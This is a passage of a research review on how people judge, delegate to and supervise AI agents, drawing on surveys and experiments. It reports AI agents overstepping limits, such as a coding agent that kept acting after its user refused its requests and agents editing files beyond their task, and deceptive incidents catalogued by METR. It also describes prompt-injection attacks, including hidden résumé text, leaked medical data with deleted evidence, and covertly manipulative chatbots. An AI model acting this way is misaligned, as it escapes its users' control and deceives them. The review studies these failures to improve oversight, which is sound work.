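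Users who blame themselves for an agent's error have no reason to trust the agent less. This may partly explain why participants rated the agents highly for usability, with averages from 69.2 to 90.6 out of 100 depending on the agent and task. Novelty may also have raised the scores, as may the choice of tasks, which Shome and colleagues had checked were simple enough to complete. OpenAI has since folded Operator into ChatGPT, so the error count is no guide to today's products. The participants' explanations are more likely to still apply, because users still have to guess what happened when an agent stalls without giving a reason.

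Some of the participants' guesses were about how agents work in general. One thought that hiding the running log might make Manus faster. When Operator prompted another to take control and sign in to a slide-making service, she thought it was handing the whole job back to her.

### Overreach: familiar to developers, rarely mentioned by the public

Several practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they had seen an agent go beyond its task. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited a project's README. A third was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode where it was supposed to ask before acting. After he refused several requests, it stopped asking and carried on. He thought it had found a way around his refusals, but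 could not tell whether the workaround stayed within the limits he had meant to set.

No one knows how many of the 115 survey respondents had similar experiences. Salerno and colleagues drafted a question about unexpected behaviour but dropped it after a trial because the fixed answers seemed too restrictive. The survey does show that respondents care about scope. Two-thirds (67.3%) were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 81.3% were more likely to grant access with clear limits. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%), their email or other personal information (58.9%), or full administrative control of the computer (56.1%). Only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether.

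The wider public seems to think less about control, although the evidence is indirect. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, such as booking travel or tracking medication. Each person considered nine tasks and, for each one they wanted the AI to do at least a little of, described in their own words how it should do it. Of 2,156 usable descriptions, 17.2% mentioned accuracy, safety or reliability, 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did, and 3.3% asked for sources, reasons or proof that it had done the job.

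Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work but a human keeps the final say. Some answers fit this description, such as one from a participant who wanted an agent to arrange an appointment but ask before confirming it. Still, 8.8% is a small share to support a claim about what people often want. Two-thirds of the descriptions (66.2%) asked the AI to help or work alongside the person, which suggests that people want to stay involved, but someone can help plan a trip without checking what the agent buys. The 8.8% figure also doesn't prove that the rest would accept overreach. Participants were asked how the AI should do the task, not what might go wrong, and people may not think to ask for something they take for granted.

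### Manipulation: behaviour without much evidence on belief

A user may expect an agent to make mistakes and overreach without knowing that the text it reads may contain instructions from a stranger. Neither survey shows how many users are unaware of this. Wheeler and colleagues asked about trust, cost and privacy but not about outsiders taking control of the agent, and their analysis of the written answers has no separate theme for this worry. Salerno and colleagues report no question about it.

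The survey's respondents favoured read-only access above any other precaution, and 98.1% were more willing to grant an agent permission on that condition. Read-only access prevents wrong deletions and unwanted edits, but it does much less against prompt injection, because the attacker's text reaches the agent through what it reads. The preference therefore suggests that prompt injection was not the respondents' main concern. They may have understood the risk and relied on other safeguards, but the survey doesn't show whether they did.

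Concern about privacy is not a substitute for awareness of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A person who worries that a chatbot's maker will keep her documents is worrying about a company she chose, whereas the hidden instructions may come from someone she has never heard of. The remedies also differ. Deleting names from a document before uploading it protects the people named but leaves any hidden instruction in place.

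There is better evidence on whether people use chatbots in ways that put them at risk. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). They asked whether people uploaded material they had not created, which could contain planted instructions, and whether they had connected the chatbot to other programs, which could let those instructions do damage.

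| | At work (601 users) | In leisure time (763 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded material made by someone else | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Gave the chatbot access to other programs | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Did both | 12.0% | 8.3% |

The people in the bottom row met both conditions for a harmful prompt injection, though not necessarily at the same time, and nothing in the survey suggests that anyone attacked them. The figures are also more than two years old and describe chatbots with added connections, whereas delegated agents combine both conditions by design.

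Grosse and Ebert then looked for traits that predicted which people connected a chatbot to other programs at work. The only significant predictor was whether their employer allowed chatbots. Self-rated knowledge and worry about security and privacy made no significant difference. This resembles nominal awareness, but people can worry about security in general without understanding prompt injection, so the result does not show what they would do if they understood it.

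### Loyalty: whose interests the agent serves

An agent might also put its maker's or a seller's interests ahead of its user's. Suppose a travel-booking agent chooses a decent hotel, within budget and on the right dates, over a better one because the decent hotel pays the agent's maker a commission. The user would find no mistake by checking the booking, the agent did what she asked, and no outsider hijacked it. She couldn't notice the problem without knowing which hotels the agent passed over.

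Wheeler and colleagues asked participants, for every task, how far the agent would be "optimized for the platform provider's business goals" rather than for the user's needs. Theirs is one of the few surveys to ask about loyalty, but their account of the results gives no figure for the answers, so we can't tell from it how far users doubt an agent's loyalty.

Grosse and Ebert came closer with a question about data. Of their participants, 35.8% knew that their chatbot's maker might use what they typed to improve its models, 53.8% did not know, and 10.5% believed that it did not. Asked about opting out, 76.5% were unsure whether they could. The participants who did not know about this use of their data, or did not believe in it, had missed or rejected one ordinary way a company can benefit from its users' conversations, but this does not show that they believed the chatbot's advice was impartial.

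*Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm Accenture, found that perceived impartiality became a key condition when consumers considered letting an agent shop entirely on its own. It also reports that 37% of loyal customers would let an agent switch them to another brand if it fitted them better. These customers would be relying on the agent to judge what is better for them, and the figure does not show whether they had considered that a brand might pay to influence the choice.

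### What people want to delegate, and what they do delegate

Users' beliefs about mistakes, overreach and manipulation might affect what they hand over to an AI. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people's willingness to hand over a task depended heavily on what it was. On a scale from 0 (the AI does none of it) to 4 (the AI does all of it), the average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Across all tasks, people wanted the AI to do everything in 15.0% of cases and nothing in 16.0%.

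Participants trusted an AI agent somewhat less than a human worker, with averages of 3.02 and 3.41 on a five-point scale. A team of both scored 3.43. Those who trusted the agent more also wanted to delegate more, by about half a point on the delegation scale for each extra point of trust, after adjustment for other factors. Worry about privacy was not linked to how much people wanted to delegate. Personal finance tied with mental health for the greatest privacy concern, yet people would have handed over a financial task completely in 17.0% of cases, which was above average.

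Participants were more willing to hand over an entire task in communication than in any other area (25.3% of cases). This area included replying to emails and dealing with customer service, which carry a risk of manipulation because the agent has to read what strangers write. Participants may have judged the benefit worth the risk, or they may not have thought of the risk.

These tasks were hypothetical, and most of the participants liked AI and thought they knew a fair amount about it. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded what people actually did. They built a web application for managing posts and user accounts, and 73 undergraduates worked through the same 16 tasks in it. Of these, 23 had only the usual menus and forms, 25 could also ask an AI assistant to do the work, and 25 had the assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

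The researchers expected students to keep the riskier jobs for themselves, but found little sign of it. Students with access to the assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for both deleting something and looking something up, 0.35 for creating a record and 0.25 for updating one. These differences were not statistically significant. Differences between students mattered more than the type of task, accounting for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Some students hardly used it even when told to rely on it.

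This seems to contradict the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 69.2% of developers were less likely to let an agent delete files. But the students were deleting records in an application built only for the experiment, so a wrong deletion would have done them little harm. After each successful action, the program also took them to the affected page, where they could see the result. Delegating a deletion under those conditions may have been reasonable. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because a count of messages doesn't show whether a request was made carefully.

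Their finding about individuals is more worrying for calibrated delegation. If people have a fixed habit of delegating much or little, whatever the task, some will rely on an agent where it is weak and others will avoid it where it is strong. The average could look well calibrated even if hardly anyone was. It is unknown whether people would keep the habit after a serious error.

### Why two consumer surveys seem to disagree

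Two commercial surveys from 2026 appear to conflict on how far people trust AI agents. The Accenture report found that 74% of consumers would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that half of the 1,442 Australian adults surveyed by Conjointly, a market research firm in Sydney, would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them first.

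Most of the conflict disappears once the questions are set out in full.

| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Would trust an agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them | 74% |
| Wright and colleagues | Would have an agent carry out specific instructions, such as returning an item | 74% |
| Wright and colleagues | Would let an agent choose a purchase, then approve it themselves | 32% |
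| Wright and colleagues | Would let an agent start and complete purchases on its own, within limits | 9% |
| Laguilles | Would let an agent add to a shopping list without approval | 25% |
| Laguilles | Would let an agent book flights or holidays without approval | 8% |
| Laguilles | Would let an agent make a purchase without approval | 7% |
| Laguilles | Would let an agent do none of the ten tasks without checking first | 50% |

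The surveys found 9% and 7% when they asked nearly the same question, about purchases without approval. The 74% comes from a comparison that applied only to shopping and that measures respondents' opinions of their best friends as well as of the agent. A respondent may trust an agent more than her best friend to buy a washing machine because her friend knows nothing about washing machines, and still insist on approving the order. Hale (2026), *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*, covered the Accenture report for the technology site TechRadar, but the headline left out the purchase and so turned a claim about shopping into one about trust in general.

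The samples also differed. Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries, including Australia, Brazil, India and the United Arab Emirates. Country clearly makes some difference, since 40% of the 1,385 Americans Conjointly also surveyed would allow none of the ten tasks, compared with 50% of the Australians. Age made a larger difference, as 38% of Australians under 30 would consider using a personal agent, compared with only 12% of those over 55.

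Accenture advises companies on AI and online commerce, and its report urges brands to prepare for customers who shop through agents, so a high figure for trust helps it sell its services. That may have influenced which number it put first, though it prints the 9% on the same page as the 74%. Conjointly sells market research and has a less obvious stake in the answer. Nothing indicates that either firm distorted its data.

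Neither survey asked people why they would not delegate more. The half of Australians who would not let an agent do anything unchecked might fear errors, hackers or a biased seller, or they might like choosing restaurants themselves. Willingness to delegate therefore does not measure what people believe about agents' failures.

### How the beliefs compare with current failure rates

Users have some reason to distrust agents' reports. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overreached and acted deceptively. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The catalogue covers only known incidents, so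 it cannot show how often they happen, and some came from METR's own tests rather than ordinary use.

Overreach is hard to count even in tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute used another model to search its test records for violations, and it treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because that model may miss some.

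Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run prompt injection tests on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026, and published the results. Success rates varied widely between products.

| Model | Setting | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Automatic review | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic review | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

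Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against every model. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, for instance by leaking private data or committing fraud. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.8%) with automatic review and 137 (19%) with full access. No attack on the Claude models succeeded with automatic review, and an average of 0.09% succeeded without it.

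Zero out of 720 is a good result, but it does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, they would rule out a rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But repeats of one scenario probably tend to end the same way, and 72 independent scenarios would only rule out a rate above about 4%. The testers had also tuned their attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a determined attacker could tune new ones on the current product. Anthropic paid for the comparison and sells one of the products compared. It acknowledges that the tests left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and that OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards. These rates also do not give the chance that an attack will succeed in somebody's inbox, because the test scenarios are not a sample of everyday work.

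Even with these reservations, no single belief can be accurate for all agents. A user who expected about one attack in 17 to succeed would be right about GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review in these tests, but would trust the Claude models too little. Users would also need to know the agent's settings, because injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol more than three times as often with full access as with automatic review. Resistance to injections also does not show how often an agent makes mistakes or exceeds its task.

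Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how well they understood their agents' behaviour in general, and Conjointly asked about "a personal AI agent" without naming one. The answers cannot show whether a person knows which model is reading her email today or what it may do without asking her.

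## Do users notice when an agent has been manipulated?

Users usually do not notice. In the largest experiment on the question, Li and colleagues had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had, in effect, already taken over. People reported something odd in about one task in twelve when the only protection was a notice at the start, and in one task in four when an alert interrupted them. A successful attack can clearly get past most people. It is less certain how good their judgement is, because the study describes no tasks with an uncompromised agent for comparison.

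### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), which imitates ordinary office work with a chat window, a working webmail account, résumés and a code project. They found participants through Prolific, a recruitment service for paid research. The sample was more educated and technical than the public: 89.1% had at least a bachelor's degree, 39.3% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and about half used AI every day.

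Before starting, 97.0% of participants reported moderate to complete trust in AI systems to do tasks accurately. 75.9% said they often or always double-checked the output, and about as many were very or extremely confident that they could spot problems in it. They then took a short tutorial that encouraged them to treat the tasks as normal work. Each person completed three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes.

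In five of the tasks, the attacker had planted instructions in something the agent read, such as a job advertisement, a patient's questionnaire or a web page. Three attacks exploited the agent's memory. In one of these, the agent booked a medical appointment and then a flight, and copied information about the user's recent heart surgery into the airline's "special requests" box. In the last task, the attacker had altered the description of a taxi-booking tool so that the agent overstated a rival firm's fare by $10.

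The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of trial runs. The experiment therefore measures what people notice once an attack has succeeded. It does not show how often attacks succeed against current products, some of which resist them far better.

Each participant saw one of three warnings. The weakest was a static notice at the start of the session. The next was an icon and short warning beside every reply. The strongest was an alert that stopped the work when the agent produced suspicious output and stayed until the participant acknowledged it.

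The researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output seemed "unusual or questionable", and counted "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. Participants who gave either answer then described what had bothered them. If the description matched the attack, the researchers counted it as a correct identification.

### How a hidden note misleads a hiring assistant

In the hiring task, the participant plays a manager choosing the best candidate for a job. She gives the agent a set of résumés and asks for a recommendation. One of the PDF files contains invisible text instructing the agent to credit that candidate with a superior education and extensive experience in mathematics, which the job description lists as a priority. The agent reads this text along with the rest of the file, ranks the candidate higher and gives reasons that fit the job.

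If the manager reads only the recommendation, she finds nothing wrong with it, because the attacker chose the praise to match what she was looking for. If she opens the résumé, she sees a normal page. Her best chance is to look for a specific claim, such as the experience in mathematics, in the visible text. If she can't find it, she knows that the recommendation is unsound but not why, since the agent may have invented the claim by itself.

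In the study, she would count as having noticed something without identifying the attack. That might be enough for the hiring decision, since she can reject an unsupported claim whatever its origin. But her next step depends on the cause. If the agent invented the detail, she has reason to check its other claims, whereas a planted instruction is a reason to stop the agent before it reads more files from that source.

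### What participants noticed

| Warning | Tasks in which the participant noticed something | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 47 of 549 | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 36 of 180 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 45 of 180 | 25.0% |

The 8.6% that Li and colleagues present as a share of participants is almost certainly a share of tasks. They report that 6.8% of the 69 technical professionals who saw the static notice noticed an attack. No whole number of people out of 69 gives that percentage, but 14 of their 207 tasks does. The other percentages work out the same way, and the counts in the table are calculated on that basis. The paper also lists 85 people who noticed an attack, so 28% of participants noticed at least one in their three tasks. That is better than the 8.6% figure suggests, but the other 72% missed every attack they met.

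Fewer people could say what had happened. The share of tasks in which people identified it correctly ranged from 2.7% with the static notice to 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of those who received the static notice had noticed it.

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. One attack made the agent write the German word "Universität" in an English cover letter. People noticed something odd in 6.3% of these tasks with the static notice and 40% with the alert. In a web-search task with invented citations, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for the taxi fares, and from 9.3% to 15% for an email agent that sent out private information and deleted the evidence. If the alert group was split evenly, about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people.

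Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A person who stops to reread a letter can see a strange word, but checking a fare means opening another service, and checking for a deleted email means searching for something that is no longer there. This supports both the interface view and the cost-benefit view, because an interruption prompts people to check but helps only if a quick check can turn up evidence.

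### Six ways of missing an attack

Li and colleagues identified six habits of thought in participants' written answers that lead people to miss attacks. The most common was tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on finishing the task that they have no attention left for anything else. An IT professional who missed the warnings said he had been "more focused on solving problems". Others did only partial verification, checking the agent's first few results and trusting the rest.

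Some people recognised a security risk but accepted it to save time, a habit the researchers call utility override. In algorithmic adherence, people took good performance as evidence of safety, as if an agent that writes good code must also be protected against attackers. In vigilance degradation, people gradually became less careful after good experiences. A teacher who used to think that AI needed double or triple checking decided that this agent "was just fine".

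The sixth habit, transparency preference, explains why, among people who missed the attack, those who saw the reminder or the alert often reported a larger rise in trust than those who saw only the static notice. They took the warning as a sign of a careful manufacturer. One said that the alert had made her more aware of threats and had "improved my overall sense of safety". These people had looked for a problem and missed a real attack, but the same reaction may be reasonable when someone checks after a warning and there is nothing to find.

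The researchers also propose that the habits reinforce one another, so that people check a useful agent less, trust it more as a result, and then defer to it completely. That is plausible, but a single session with three tasks cannot show this sequence. The quotations show what some people thought, but not how common each habit was or which habits caused people to miss an attack.

### Are experts worse at noticing?

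Technical professionals noticed manipulation less often than other participants under all three warnings: 6.8% against 9.6% with the static notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, professionals never noticed anything wrong, while other participants did in 8.1% of cases. Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox, and suggest that professionals used their knowledge to judge whether the code was good but did not ask whether somebody had tampered with the process that produced it.

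The explanation may be right, but the evidence for the paradox is weak. Across the three warnings, professionals noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) and others in 84 of 552 (15.2%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, and the researchers report no significance test for it. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave no visible protection. That still weakens the hope that general technical knowledge will make people good supervisors, though knowing about prompt injection in particular might still help.

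### What the experiment leaves open

Without a comparison with clean tasks, nobody can work out how often participants would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. Calculating d′ requires that false-alarm rate. Suppose that people with the static notice would have been suspicious of 2% of clean tasks, and that the alert raised this to 10%. Then d′ would be about 0.69 with the notice and 0.61 with the alert, so people would have caught three times as many attacks without getting better at telling attacks from normal work. If the alert had left the false-alarm rate at 2%, d′ would have doubled to about 1.38, and the published results are consistent with either case.

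Accurate descriptions of the attack are some evidence that people understood what had happened and were not just nervous. This evidence is most convincing for the static notice, although accurate descriptions are rarest there, because the alert appeared when the output was suspicious and may have pointed people towards the answer. The alert also depended on the platform knowing when to interrupt. A real product would need a detector, which would sometimes miss attacks and sometimes interrupt when there was no attack, and people would learn how far to rely on it.

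Participants may also have had more warning than an ordinary victim would. In the sample questionnaire for the cover-letter task, they are asked about anything odd and then told that hidden content had manipulated a letter. The researchers say they asked about oddities after all three tasks. But if participants filled in each questionnaire right after its task, they already knew of one attack when they began the next, and unsuspecting people would do worse than these figures suggest.

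The same item also weakens Li and colleagues' claim that people recognise risky tasks but fail to act on that knowledge. They base this on participants rating the attack on the medical agent the most serious (4.33 out of 5) but noticing it only 7.3% of the time. Participants gave the rating after the questionnaire had told them about the attack, so it reflects hindsight and is not evidence that they were aware of the risk while they worked.

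Inconsistent group sizes also weaken the comparison between warnings. The methods section lists 101, 103 and 99 people in the three groups, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. Random assignment in equal shares would practically never produce the second set. If those sizes are right, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The gap between the static notice and the alert is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the reminder and the alert (36 versus 45 of 180 tasks) could be.

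It is also unclear whether trusting people miss more attacks. The 85 people who noticed an attack had begun with slightly less trust in AI than the 218 who did not (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). But in a second analysis, people with high and low initial trust noticed attacks at almost identical rates, 8.3% and 8.2%. These rates are far below the 14.1% for all tasks, so the second analysis seems to cover mainly people who saw the static notice, which might explain the conflict. The difference was larger for trust in the particular agent: people with low trust in its output noticed something in 23.2% of tasks, compared with 7.0% for the rest. However, they rated that trust after seeing the output, so noticing something strange may have caused the distrust.

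Finally, Li and colleagues present being deceived as a lesson, writing in their introduction that over 90% of deceived users reported increased caution. In the results, that figure covers only people in the reminder and alert groups who had noticed an attack. It therefore leaves out most of the people who were fooled, and it reflects only what users said they intended to do.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

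No replication of the HAT-Lab study seems to have appeared yet. The closest to a second test is *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied manipulation that anyone can see. Dark patterns are web designs that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. In the main experiment, 22 people each did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. They approved the agent's actions by letting the video run and refused them by skipping it.

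Averaged over the 16 designs, 85% of people supervising an agent escaped the manipulation, compared with 72% of people working alone. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two.

Much of the benefit came from the agent. In an earlier phase, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 designs unsupervised. Its supervisors did almost perfectly on those 11 tasks, mostly by leaving it alone. In the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user what to do, so these tasks better test the supervisors' own judgment.

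| Design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings already selected against the user's interest | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so no single row is strong evidence. Together, the rows suggest that supervisors did better than people on their own (54% against 33% on average) but still let nearly half of these manipulations through.

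Participants also escaped some manipulations without recognising them. Many stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Stopping protected them here, but on an honest website it would have left the task unfinished. Every website contained a manipulation, as in HAT-Lab, so the results don't show whether participants used good judgement or were just ready to stop.

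People reported noticing no manipulative design in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the interviews also suggest that supervising an agent made people less aware of manipulation. Four participants admitted that they had looked only at the product the agent selected and had missed pressure tactics attached to the others. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and realised that they might be too small. Participants also had less attention for the website because they were trying to work out what the agent was doing. Eight described switching back and forth between its written plan and its live actions, and 13 had to guess why it had done something.

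Two of the models tested in the earlier phase noted in their written reasoning that a data-sharing box was already ticked, but left it ticked because the task did not require them to change it. A supervisor who read that reasoning could have spotted the problem if she recognised that the ticked box mattered.

### When the agent works for an advertiser

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* found that an outside provider can steer an agent's recommendations towards its own aims without reading private data or gaining new access.

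Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether shoppers notice when a system favours sponsored products. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some people used a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher. Others used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time. Afterwards, everyone was asked whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The study measured detection accuracy as the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and gave anyone who saw no bias a score of zero.

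| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

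If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Roughly three times as many did when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. Only 22.3% of the people who used this chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually identified it correctly, since 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored.

The chatbot with neutral descriptions gives a rough baseline for suspicion, though an imperfect one because it put sponsored books first. About 10% of its users reported bias, based on figures from Salvi and colleagues. Compared with that baseline, the 22.3% who reported bias under open persuasion gives a d′ of about 0.5, and the 14.6% under hidden persuasion gives about 0.25, so users could only just tell the difference.

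The chatbot's method helps to explain why manipulation can go unnoticed. It praised sponsored books, but a sale was most strongly associated with how it described the other books, which it hedged with caveats or covered in a few flat words. A shopper can discount a sales pitch, but she is less likely to notice the lack of praise for a book she has never heard of.

The harm here was slight. The sponsored titles were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the rest, and people kept their chosen book instead of taking a $1 bonus about as often whichever system they had used. People also made the final choice themselves, a step that an agent with permission to buy would remove.

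Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, included a neutral agent, which HAT-Lab lacks. They gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems and an AI adviser. The neutral adviser tried to help, while the manipulative ones secretly pushed people towards a harmful option. Some of the manipulative advisers also had a list of psychological tactics. In the financial problems, nobody with the neutral adviser said unprompted that they suspected ulterior motives, compared with 13.2% of people with the manipulative adviser that had no list and 28.9% with the one that did. In the emotional problems, the figures were 2.5%, 8.1% and 9.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

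These rates are approximate because each group had only about 40 people. Nobody asked participants directly about hidden motives, so more may have had doubts than mentioned them. Still, the financial result is the best evidence that suspicion can rise when there is something to suspect and stay low otherwise. But suspicion did little to protect people overall. Around 60% of financial choices moved to a harmful option with either manipulative adviser, and most people rated both advisers as helpful.

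### Why some warnings work and others do not

The "Sponsored" labels raised detection but did not significantly reduce sales, whereas in two other experiments disclosure greatly reduced an AI's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any label, the chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no difference (13.1 points), which is unsurprising because at least 98% of people in every group already knew it was AI. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

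In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a display that exposed manipulation during a conversation. The 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, half of them saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, those participants also saw tags on replies that used a manipulative tactic, and a click highlighted the manipulative words and named the aim they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants without the display.

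The content of a warning seems to matter more than its presence. The "AI-generated" label added nothing people didn't already know. The "Sponsored" label marked a book as sponsored, but the chatbot's arguments still looked like honest advice. The two successful disclosures gave people a reason to reread those arguments. The stakes may matter too, since people have more reason to defend their opinions or savings than to resist a recommendation for a decent novel.

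Neither success would be easy to repeat with a hijacked agent, because both displays drew on the manipulator's own instructions or plans, which an attacker will not reveal. Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the conversation alone and gave up. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled 100 replies by hand, and an automatic classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. Both experiments also showed the disclosure only to people who faced a persuasive or manipulative chatbot, so they did not test whether a mistaken warning would turn people against good advice.

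Users can't detect some attacks by rereading the agent's answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed it. In one scenario, a user asks for her urgent emails, and planted text makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Every line of the summary could be accurate, so to find the omission she would have to search the inbox herself, which is the task she gave the agent.

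### An experiment that would settle the question

A better test would give people the same tasks with and without an attack. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) showed that this is practical for conversations, with 1,035 people who talked to manipulative and non-manipulative chatbots. For delegated agents, each participant might do ten tasks over several days, one of them manipulated and one or two containing an ordinary mistake. The researchers would reveal nothing until the end, and would record whether the participant approved, checked or stopped each action before it took effect, rather than asking later whether anything had seemed odd.

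One group would see no protection, another a general reminder, a third an alert that sometimes gives false alarms, and a fourth a display that links each of the agent's claims to the visible text behind it. In the hiring task, the display would show that no visible text supports the claim of experience in mathematics. Some people in every group would first learn how prompt injection works, to separate the effect of understanding it from the effect of the display. The attacks should vary in how much evidence they leave, from a false claim that anyone can look up to an email that disappears without notice.

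With 200 people in each group, there would be 200 manipulated tasks and at least 1,400 clean ones per group, enough to distinguish a 10% catch rate from a 20% one and to estimate false alarms closely. If the display raised d′ whether or not people had learned about injection, that would support the interface view. If it raised d′ only for those who had, users would need both understanding and evidence. If nothing raised d′ for the attacks that leave no trace, software would have to stop them. HAT-Lab, which Li and colleagues have released for other researchers to use, already provides much of the equipment, and removing the planted text from its files would produce clean versions of most of its tasks.

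## Do users notice an agent's ordinary mistakes?

Users miss many of an agent's ordinary mistakes, even though these should be easier to notice than manipulation because nobody tries to hide them. In the most detailed experiment, programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 faults that gave no outward sign (39%). When they missed one, they were usually confident in the work. Most had checked it, but rarely in a way that could have exposed the fault.

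### Six programming tasks with correct and faulty code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. They checked its output less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did so knowingly, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that on busy days they could do it without noticing. A third had started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

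The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent to do them with. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a fault that the study's automatic checks did not catch. In the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

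The tasks came in two rounds of three, one of each kind, and participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round. Half of the solutions that passed the checks at the first attempt were wrong. Participants knew that a pass guaranteed little, but they did not know this rate.

### Feeling careful, acting carefully and catching the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful people feel they are, measured by having them rate their own confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as rereading the requirements or running a new example. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the fault.

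Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether a fault had been fixed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent fault survived, the participant's confidence was 4 or 5. This doesn't fit well with the cost-benefit view, because a person who skips a check to save effort should still recognize that the work may be wrong. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and deserved less effort, but the ratings suggest that most people stopped checking because they believed they had a correct solution.

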